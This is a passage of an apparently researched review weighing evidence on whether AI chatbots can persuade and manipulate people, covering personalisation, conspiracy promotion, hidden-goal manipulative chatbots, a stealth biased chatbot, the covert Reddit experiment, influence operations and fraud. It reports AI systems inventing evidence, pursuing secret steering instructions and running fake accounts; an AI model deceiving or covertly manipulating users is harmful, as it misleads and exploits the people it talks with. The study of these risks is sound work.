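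Other experiments have mostly had similar results. In 2024, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages for more than 8,000 people, and the messages that matched a reader's demographic and political profile were no more persuasive than the best generic one. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) describes an experiment by Lisa Argyle and colleagues in which AI-written arguments changed attitudes significantly, but personalised messages were only modestly more effective than a well-written general one.

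Although these average effects are small, a few people could still be strongly affected. That would matter to an operator who could identify those people beforehand, but no experiment so far has shown that anyone can.

### Why the results conflict

Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Akbulut and colleagues contrast the small effects in the British study with a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, which found that messages ChatGPT adapted to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. They suggest that the studies defined and carried out personalisation differently. The 2024 study also relied largely on people's own ratings of how persuasive a message was, and people can rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds. For this reason, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which studies an AI that adapts to people's bodily signals, treats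 people's impressions and the actual influence on them as separate outcomes. It cites experiments on charitable giving in which changes to an AI's emotional language or apparent personality affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

The measured benefit of personalisation also depends on what it is compared with. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested personalised, generic and wrongly personalised appeals for donations. The personalised appeals raised more money than the generic ones only in the second of two studies, while the wrongly personalised appeals did worse than the generic ones in both. An experiment without the generic appeals would have found an advantage for personalisation both times, even though a charity in the first study would have had no reason to personalise.

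Bad matches are also a practical problem for an operator who has to guess each person's personality. Suppose a correctly matched message gains one extra donation per hundred people and a wrongly matched one loses one. If the personality estimate is right 69% of the time, the average gain is only 0.38 donations per hundred people. The operator could use only high-confidence estimates, but would have no tailored message for most people.

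The explanation with the best experimental support is that a strong general argument leaves little for personalisation to add. If a fact about hospital waiting times persuades both young and old, an AI gains little by knowing a reader's age. This would explain why the models in the *Science* study gained more from facts than from profiles. Conversation may make a profile even less useful, because an AI can answer the objections a participant types without having any personal data. But conversation cannot be the whole explanation, since Hackenburg and Margetts found no advantage from personalisation in messages that nobody could reply to.

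Researchers have partly tested whether the data were too shallow. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) showed people a range of political messages to find out which suited each kind of voter. For one of two policies, messages chosen by a single characteristic, such as party, were at least 70% more effective than those chosen by other strategies. Using more characteristics didn't improve the results further. The written explanations in the *Science* study went deeper than demographics but also added little. More of the same kind of information therefore seems unlikely to help much, at least with political opinions.

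Experiments have barely tested the kind of personal knowledge that people fear most. An operator who knows that someone is behind on the rent, is afraid of losing custody of a child or trusts a particular cousin could use that to choose what to offer or threaten, and whom to impersonate. Age and party affiliation are poor substitutes for such details. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalisation of any kind, and most of the others measured the effect of a single static message. Ethics committees would have good reason to stop researchers from exploiting participants' debts or fears.

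The closest evidence comes from phishing, in which fraudsters send messages that trick people into clicking a link. Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) divided 101 volunteers into four groups. For one group, an AI searched the web for information about each person and wrote them an email based on their work or interests. In that group 54% clicked the link, compared with 12% in the group that received an ordinary phishing email. The personalised emails may also have been better written, so the experiment does not show how much the personal details mattered. But it measured an action, and it tested whether a message could get someone's attention, which the political experiments left out because they paid people to read or reply. An email about a recipient's own project is more likely to be opened. Personal knowledge may therefore help an operator more with getting a target's attention and trust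 than with winning an argument.

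## How far a conversation with AI changes beliefs and actions

An operator who has the target's attention still has to change what the target does. This is the fourth of the six premises, and the best evidence on it comes from experiments in which people talk with a chatbot for a few minutes, then report an opinion or decide whether to act. On average, chatbots change both opinions and actions, though what works on one differs from what works on the other. Most people who would not have acted without the conversation still do not act after it.

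### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which found little benefit from personalisation, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for one side, and then rated their agreement again. They could leave with full pay after two exchanges, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes.

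People changed their minds more when they talked with a model than when they read its writing. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about 10.5.

A model's size mattered less than its post-training, the further training a developer gives it after it has learned from a huge body of text. Across all the models, using ten times as much computing power in the initial training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were probably the same size but had different post-training were 3.5 points apart, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

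Hackenburg and colleagues also post-trained models to persuade. Their most successful method used a reward model, a second model trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, moved opinions by 7.3 points without this method and by 2.3 points more with it. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar to leave much choice. Training open models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations had no detectable effect on their persuasiveness.

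Post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%. It made one model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator can therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a large AI company's help and without being limited by the safeguards on that company's models.

The instructions given to a model also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers tried eight sets, including instructions to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, and to ask questions and listen sympathetically. The most effective set told the model to supply facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from just telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Moral appeals and sympathetic listening did worse than that basic instruction.

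The strategies that led the models to make the most checkable claims generally changed opinions most. Each extra claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. This pattern alone does not prove that the claims caused the shift, because a chatbot that makes more claims may also differ in other ways. But other researchers have found the same pattern in elections. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, in which chatbots persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

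### Whether the facts have to be true

In the *Science* study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but accuracy was lower in the most persuasive conditions. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. They also estimated that combining the most persuasive models, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. With this combination, about 30% of claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average condition.

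The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive. Ordinary political questions have facts on both sides, so a chatbot can usually make its case without false claims.

Conspiracy theories are a harder test because most of them have little true evidence in their favour. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory. With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against it. Removing the model's safeguards made no significant difference.

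One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. The researchers then had the chatbot correct its false claims, and the participant's confidence fell to 10%. This was an extreme case, but across the whole group, the corrections also left average belief slightly lower than before the experiment.

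The researchers next told the model to use only accurate arguments. The share of clearly false claims it made when promoting a theory fell from 23% to 6%, and the average increase in belief shrank from 11.9 points to 4.6. The increase was smaller partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations. In some of these, it began with accurate facts and ended by arguing against the theory. When it followed the instructions, it kept 64% of its earlier effect by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion.

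This experiment is much more direct evidence about manipulation than the political experiments, because the chatbot deceived people about matters of fact. It shows that deception can work and that people find it hard to detect during a conversation. The participants had chosen theories they were already unsure about, so the experiment does not show how firm sceptics would respond.

Costello and colleagues also estimated how the gap between the effects of promoting a theory and arguing against it varied with participants' characteristics. The gap was about 39 points in the most susceptible quarter of participants and 17.5 in the least susceptible quarter. People who trusted AI changed their beliefs more in both directions, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Age and political views were not reliably related to susceptibility. An operator might therefore improve the odds by picking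 people who trust AI, though an average for a quarter of the participants is a weak basis for predicting how one person will respond.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, that compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders. In the three experiments on political opinions, the human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers in an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent an average of eight paid hours on research. The researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000. They did not tell the people being persuaded whether their partner was human.

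| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They became a little more persuasive, but the improvement was not statistically significant. No individual persuader in the experiments with debaters and members of the public did reliably better than the AI.

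The researchers also counted how many people changed sides, which a shift in points does not show. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. Some of those who switched had probably started near the middle, so a small shift was enough. The AI was more persuasive than a world-class debater, but about half of the opponents who talked with it did not change sides.

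The AI's advantage came largely from its speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, the estimated difference between it and the coached debaters was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 points either way.

The limit cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12, which supports the view that chatbots are persuasive because they provide a lot of information. The limit is a better test of this than the correlation in the *Science* study because the researchers deliberately slowed the AI down. It still does not completely isolate the effect of the claims, since people also enjoyed the slower AI less and felt less understood by it. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association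 with persuasion, and how much people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was false.

The AI and the human persuaders competed in typed text, which favors fast writers. The researchers had also disabled copying and pasting, so the humans could not use prepared answers. Canvassers normally work face to face, and people speak much faster than they type, so the AI's lead might be smaller in a spoken conversation. It might also be smaller against someone the listener already knows and trusts.

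### From opinions to actions

In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues ran two experiments with 14,779 people in total. A persuasive conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second. The second experiment used newer models, some different petitions and instructions designed to produce action, so it is hard to tell which change made the effect larger.

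The persuasion rate better shows what the second result means for an individual. It is the share of people who signed because of the conversation, out of all those who would not have signed without it. If about 21% of the control group signed, the conversation raised signing to about 40%. The other 79% would not have signed without it, so the persuasion rate is 0.197 / 0.79, or about 25%, assuming that the conversation put nobody off signing. The rate does not depend much on the exact share of the control group that signed, since it would be 22% if a tenth had signed and 28% if three tenths had.

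The extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters, who had rated their support above 5 on a seven-point scale beforehand, so an operator could not expect the same odds with everyone. This analysis was exploratory, and the exact pattern may not hold up in later studies. But it fits a familiar distinction in politics between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters. Someone who already thinks farmers treat mother pigs cruelly does not need much more evidence, and may never have come across a petition about it or got round to signing one.

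This may also explain why the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. In both experiments, attitudes shifted most in the conditions where people said they had learned most, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85. Reported learning had no detectable relationship with signing. In the second experiment, helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6, compared with 16.2 for giving them information about the issue.

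These differences are small compared with the effect of having any persuasive conversation. The control group talked about something unrelated, so some of the 19.7 points may come from discussing the cause for several minutes, regardless of who or what argues for it. To measure the AI's own contribution, researchers would need to compare it with another persuader who made the same request.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers at persuading people to donate to charity. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. The researchers told Claude to explain what a donation would achieve. After the conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. On average, Claude increased donations by 21 pence over the control group, while the canvassers increased them by 7 pence.

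The AI was three times as effective as the canvassers at raising money, but it was not three times as good at getting unwilling people to give. Its lead came more from larger gifts than from extra donors. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI, while the average gift among donors was 13 pence higher.

### Whether manipulative tactics help

Most of the experiments on politics and charity gave the chatbot a particular strategy, such as supplying facts, and did not try to isolate manipulation. In nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, Akbulut and colleagues tested whether manipulative tactics made a difference. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements. One group read cards that favoured one side. A second talked with Google's Gemini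 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone. A third talked with the same model, this time told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency.

The table shows the percentage of people who did each thing, calculated from the counts Akbulut and colleagues report. The rows on switching include only people who started on the opposite side.

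| Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Gave up part of a bonus to donate | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Switched preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Staked a bonus on their investment choice | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Switched preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
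| Gave up part of a bonus to try a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI worked best on investments, where it got more people both to change their stated preference and to risk a small amount of money. Its effects on donations and on paying for supplements were not statistically significant. The supplement results may be weaker because the cards were unusually convincing, or because the model's safeguards on health made it repetitive. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures.

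In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 9% when given only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions produced almost the same number of petition signatures. Telling the model to manipulate produced significantly more switching between supplements and led more people to strengthen an existing preference for a fund. It made no detectable difference on most other measures.

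Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to move towards the AI's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it cast doubt on their sources of information or disparaged other groups. These are only correlations, and the causation could be reversed. For example, a chatbot might appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, found much larger effects in a smaller experiment with 233 people. Each participant imagined having a particular problem, such as choosing a fitness tracker on a budget or dealing with criticism at work. Each problem came with four options, one good and three harmful in different ways. The harmful trackers included one that was probably a scam and one with a low initial price but an expensive subscription.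 Participants rated the options, talked with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

One version of the AI tried to help people, while another was given their scores on a short personality test and a secret instruction to steer them towards a particular harmful option. In the emotional scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in 42% of cases with the manipulative AI and 13% with the helpful one. In the financial scenarios, they did so in a little over 60% of cases with the manipulative AI. For the helpful one, the paper gives 35.8% in its summary and 28.3% in its results, so the effect was between about 26 and 33 percentage points.

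A third version also had a list of established psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt trips and false urgency, but it was no more effective at moving people to harmful options. This agrees with the results of Akbulut and colleagues. If a hidden goal is enough, an operator needs no special knowledge of psychology, and a company that checks only for obvious tactics could miss a harmful chatbot. Most participants rated the manipulative versions as helpful, although some noticed signs of an ulterior motive when choosing products.

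The large effects that Sabour and colleagues found are weak evidence about real purchases. The products had no brand names or independent reviews to look up, and nobody lost money by choosing badly. Participants were also answering for an imaginary person, so they had little reason to resist advice from an assistant that seemed better informed than they were.

### Paid attention, small stakes and fading effects

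All these experiments paid people to take part, so they avoided the problem of getting people's attention, which Simon and Tadepalli emphasise. Some also removed ordinary defences. For example, Akbulut and colleagues prohibited participants from leaving the browser window, because a quick search would have revealed that the organisations asking for donations did not exist. The results therefore apply best to people who have already chosen to talk with the system and do not check what it tells them. The *Science* participants kept talking well beyond the required two exchanges, which suggests that holding someone's attention may be easier than getting it.

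The actions also required little effort or money. In the first petition experiment, the conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points but increased donations from a bonus by only 8 pence on average. When Hackenburg and colleagues let people raise more money for the cause by clicking a screen up to 100 times, those who had talked with the persuasive AI made only 2.3 more clicks on average. That effect was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. None of the experiments tested whether a chatbot could get someone to hand over their savings or leave a job.

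A cost to someone's reputation may hold them back as well. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory and estimate how likely they would be to share it. Three of the four models promoted the theories as instructed and raised belief by between 16 and 23 points. But the share of people who would post in favour of the theory rose by at most 9 percentage points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Arguing against the theories cut the share by 24 points. A chatbot may therefore convince someone of a claim in private without getting them to defend it in public. (The fourth model, GPT-5.2, usually refused to promote the theories, and belief fell.)

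Changes of opinion fade, though not completely. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in their *Science* study again after a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. The researchers who ran the contest with human experts followed up after five to ten months. Among the people who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. If opinions had kept fading at the rate measured in the first month of the *Science* study, almost nothing would have been left after five months. The two studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of an effect disappears early and a small part may last.

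Donations showed no such lasting change. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the researchers gave people another £1 and asked again how much they wanted to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the second donation. An operator who wants to create a lasting habit would have to keep returning to the target, but influence that lasts only until the person acts is enough to get a single signature, payment or password.

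## Whether the effects hold outside the experiment

People change their minds, and sometimes act, when researchers pay them to talk with a chatbot. The fifth premise is that these effects hold in ordinary life and last long enough to matter. Political persuasion loses most of its effect outside paid conversations. Fraud loses less, partly because most fraudsters don't care which people respond.

### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

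The best test so far is a field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). It tested whether a company could change its users' politics by quietly adding an instruction to its chatbot. The researchers built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app, and emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 enrolled. After four weeks, when people were used to the service, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups.

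For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. The chatbot was to mention the policy only when a conversation already touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes or automation, at most once per conversation, and to argue its side in a sentence or two. A control group of 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instructions. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income.

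Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (SD) in the intended direction, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated answers to one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as votes. The hidden arguments would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation by 21 points.

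The effect also did not grow over time. The researchers asked one of the questions every week, and the estimated effect stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 SD, with no clear trend.

### Why the hidden arguments did so little

People may rarely have encountered the arguments, or the arguments may have had little effect on those who did. An operator could increase exposure by raising the subject more often, but increasing the effect would require more forceful arguments, which users are more likely to notice.

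Exposure was low. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on the home page. By the end, 60% had seen at least one mention. Other political subjects would have come up even less, since immigration appeared in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude were about elections or voting in late September 2026, six weeks before the midterm elections.

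But low exposure explains only part of the result, because the stealth group's persuasive conversations also had less influence than the open one. Being in the stealth group raised the chance of having at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If those conversations had worked as well as the open one, the group's average attitude would have moved by about half of 0.36 SD, or 0.18 SD, but it moved by 0.034 SD. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD on the people who had a persuasive conversation because of the instruction, a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

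The effect was probably weak partly because the persuasion was brief. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that mentioned basic income totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open one. The third of participants whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings had more persuasive conversations (1.87 on average, against 0.78 in the lowest third), but they were no more persuaded.

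Timing accounts for some of the gap too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a stealth mention could be weeks old when they measured its effect. If the open conversation's effect had faded as fast as the effects in the *Science* study, the tenfold gap would have shrunk to about fourfold after a month. People whose conversations had offered an opening for a stealth mention in the 24 hours before the final survey showed a larger effect, though they may have differed from the others in their interest in economic questions.

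The chatbot could persuade people when they were certain to discuss the subject with it. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, and randomly gave some of them a version that presented social media favourably. Attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations (SD), and a shift of 0.10 SD remained three weeks later.

People in the stealth group were also slightly more likely than the control group to think that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, though they sent about as many messages. A company whose chatbot argued harder would probably lose more goodwill. People noticed the open chatbot's persuasion far more, rating it 1.55 SD more likely than a neutral one to be trying to persuade them.

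The conditions mostly favoured the operator. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. But the participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, and the researchers did not train a model specially to persuade. Their result is strong evidence against the idea that a discreet instruction can shift the opinions of a whole user base. It is weaker evidence about what an operator could achieve by concentrating on one user, raising the subject every day and accepting the risk of discovery.

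### The covert test on Reddit

A team at the University of Zurich got much larger effects from people who did not know they were in an experiment. On Reddit's forum r/ChangeMyView, which has almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their view, they award it a "delta". *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary of its results, reports that AI accounts replied to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025.

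The team randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI. The first saw only the post. The second also received the poster's sex, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their earlier posts. The third imitated comments that had won deltas in the past. Their success rates were 17%, 18% and 9% respectively, compared with 2.7% for human commenters. The personal information made almost no difference, which is consistent with the experiments on personalisation.

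Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. Some of the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*). The team had said a researcher checked every comment for harmful or unethical content. Reddit's top lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and the university said the results would not be published (404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning.

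Linch argues that the breach of ethics makes the test more realistic, because real manipulators will lie too. That is a fair point about the AI's behaviour, but the comparison with humans is still flawed. The team randomly assigned posts among the three AI versions, not between AI and people. The AI skipped posts that required recent knowledge. For each reply, it wrote 16 drafts and posted the one another model judged best. The human figure covers every direct reply to a post, including hurried ones.

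The team also discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts because someone later deleted them. If posters who remained unconvinced were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's reported success rate is too high. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about 8%. This is a rough low estimate, since the comments probably include follow-up replies in the same discussion, but it is still about three times the human rate. The AI was probably more persuasive than the average commenter, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

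The setting was also unusually favourable to persuasion. People go to r/ChangeMyView to hear the other side, and the forum expects them to award a delta even for a partial change of mind. The best version of the AI still failed with more than four in five posters. An operator could not assume that a chosen target would post there.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI widely in 2026, but mostly for work other than talking to voters. The American Association of Political Consultants' *2026 Member Survey* (2026) found that 82% of respondents paid for AI tools, but most did not yet use agents that carry out tasks on their own. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republican campaigns polling simulated voters and testing advertisements on them. Tadepalli reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about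 90% of this money and lost badly, but that proves little, since they might have done even worse without the advertisements.

Campaign text messages resemble the experiments more closely, because a chatbot takes over when the voter replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* found that campaigns used these conversations to record what voters cared about and, in some cases, to change their minds.

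Very few people replied to the AI texts sent before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. A group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided, and just over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, but without a control group nobody can tell whether the chatbot contributed.

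Other figures are similar. Tadepalli cites a campaign with a reply rate of 1.7%, in which 10–20% of those who replied stayed in touch with the chatbot for an hour or more. The vendor Vector Political told NPR that 5–10% of people respond. But in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, it also says it sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is about 1%. The vendor's figures may differ because some people received several texts, or because it doesn't count a one-word answer as a conversation.

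Offering money does not persuade many people to talk to a chatbot about politics either. In August 2026, a news feature in *Science* reported that only 73 of about 8,000 people accepted a dollar to discuss politics with an AI, according to a Chinese summary, Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026). The figures match those from an experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). They advertised the offer on Meta, where 8,253 people saw it. Of these, 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two. Many of the rest probably scrolled past the advertisement without reading it, so their silence was not necessarily a refusal to talk about politics.

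### How reach limits the result

The share of people an operator persuades is roughly

share persuaded = reply rate × persuasion rate among those who reply

The petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues implies a persuasion rate of about 25% among people who would not otherwise have acted. If the Wisconsin chatbot had persuaded the same share of the people who replied, and none of them would otherwise have voted for Taylor, it would have won over about 2,500 people, or 0.23% of those who received a text. This estimate is generous, because signing a petition is easier than changing a vote and many replies are short. At a persuasion rate of 5%, the number would be 500.

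A better model could at most quadruple the higher estimate, because the persuasion rate cannot exceed 100%. Even then, more than 99% of the people who received a text would do what they were going to do anyway. The reply rate could grow far more. If people routinely asked their own chatbots for political advice, an operator who controlled one of those chatbots could reach them without sending any texts.

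Chen, Kalla and colleagues made a similar calculation for the whole United States. They estimated that showing their paid advertisement to 130 million adults would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. They assumed that each conversation moves votes by 5 percentage points, the effect that remained after five weeks in one of their survey experiments.

The study's comparison of the cost per persuaded voter, which Simon cites, relies on assumptions that heavily favour chatbots. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of a video advertisement's effect in a survey would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%. For chatbots, they assumed that the whole effect would survive. If they had used the experts' median, advertising would have cost about $7 per vote instead of $100, much less than the chatbot's $48 to $74.

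### Covert influence operations

States and commercial propagandists also have trouble reaching people. The operations in OpenAI's first report scored no more than 2 on a scale where 6 means a campaign provoked a policy response or a call for violence.

Anthropic described a more sophisticated case in 2025. A company that sold influence to political clients used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should like, share or ignore other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral. The operator was apparently not trying to make them go viral, because it wanted to build lasting relationships around moderate political messages.

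These reports count audiences and interactions, and neither company measured whether anyone changed their mind. Both also describe only the operations they caught.

In a 2025 study, Morgan Wack and colleagues examined a propaganda website linked to Russia before and after it began using AI. Afterward, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and survey respondents found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. So AI seems to have increased the amount of propaganda without making each article more effective.

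### Fraud

A fraudster needs the victim to do something, such as click a link, reveal a password or send money. This makes it easier to tell whether an attempt worked, and one success may be enough.

In the 2024 phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of the people sent emails written by human experts clicked, the same share as for the AI's personalised emails. This suggests that AI can match skilled fraudsters with far less labour. But with only about 25 people in each group, the true rates could easily differ by 20 points or more.

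Older people are a particular concern because they often have savings. In 2025, Heiding and colleagues, working with Reuters, sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in the United States, and about 11% clicked. That rate is lower than in the earlier experiment, but the two are hard to compare because the volunteers and emails were different. The researchers sent them no human-written emails, so the test does not show whether older people are more likely to fall for AI-written ones.

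Those experiments cannot show what happens when someone keeps trying. Grant Ho and colleagues (2025) came closer in a study of ordinary phishing, sending ten simulated phishing emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a San Diego hospital system. About 10% clicked in the first month, and more than half had clicked at least once by the end. If only a fixed group of gullible employees had been at risk, the total would have stayed near 10%. If every employee had an independent 10% chance of clicking each month, the total would have reached 57%. The result is much closer to 57%, so most people seem to be vulnerable to some message at some time.

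This is the strongest evidence in the section that persistence can succeed against a particular person. An attacker who needed a particular employee to click one link in eight months would have had better than even odds. But a click is a very small action, and many people who click stop when a page asks for their password. The attacker also could not have predicted which email would work, and click rates ranged from about 2% to 31% depending on the message.

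Romance scams require much more from the victim. The fraudster builds a relationship over weeks or months before asking for money, often for a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gilad Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI could build that kind of relationship. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with a person and an AI, believing both were human. Participants trusted the AI more, and when each partner asked them to install a harmless app, 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human. That is about ten people and four, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than sending someone one's savings. Still, the AI kept people's trust for a week, which most other experiments could not test because they used single conversations.

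Americans filed about a million complaints with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, reporting nearly $21 billion in losses, up from $16.6 billion in 2024. About 22,000 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of roughly $890 million, or about 4% of the total. Victims often cannot tell whether a fraudster used AI, and many never report the crime, so the true losses from fraud involving AI may be much higher. But total losses would have been large without AI, and these figures don't measure how much AI added to them.

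### Why fraud can pay without being reliable

A fraudster can make a good living even when nearly every attempt fails. As an invented example, suppose that sending a million messages costs $1,000 and one recipient in 10,000 loses $500. The fraudster takes $50,000 from 100 victims, but the chance of defrauding any one person picked in advance is 0.01%.

Low success rates can be deliberate. In 2012, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explained why so many fraudulent emails tell an absurd story about a Nigerian fortune. Sending emails takes little effort compared with corresponding with people who eventually become suspicious. An implausible story drives most of those people away at the start and leaves the few most likely to pay. AI reduces the work of corresponding, so fraudsters can now use more plausible stories and pursue recipients who are more doubtful. That would increase the number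 of victims, even if the AI were no more convincing than a person.

This business works because victims select themselves, but an operator who wants a particular official to leak a document cannot move on to somebody more gullible. Some criminals succeed against chosen targets. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were AI-generated fakes. A few months later, someone used a cloned voice to impersonate Ferrari's chief executive in a call to another executive at the company. The executive asked which book the chief executive had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. Successful frauds of this kind become public more often than failed ones, so nobody knows how many attempts fail for each one that succeeds.

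## What engagement-optimised feeds do to their users

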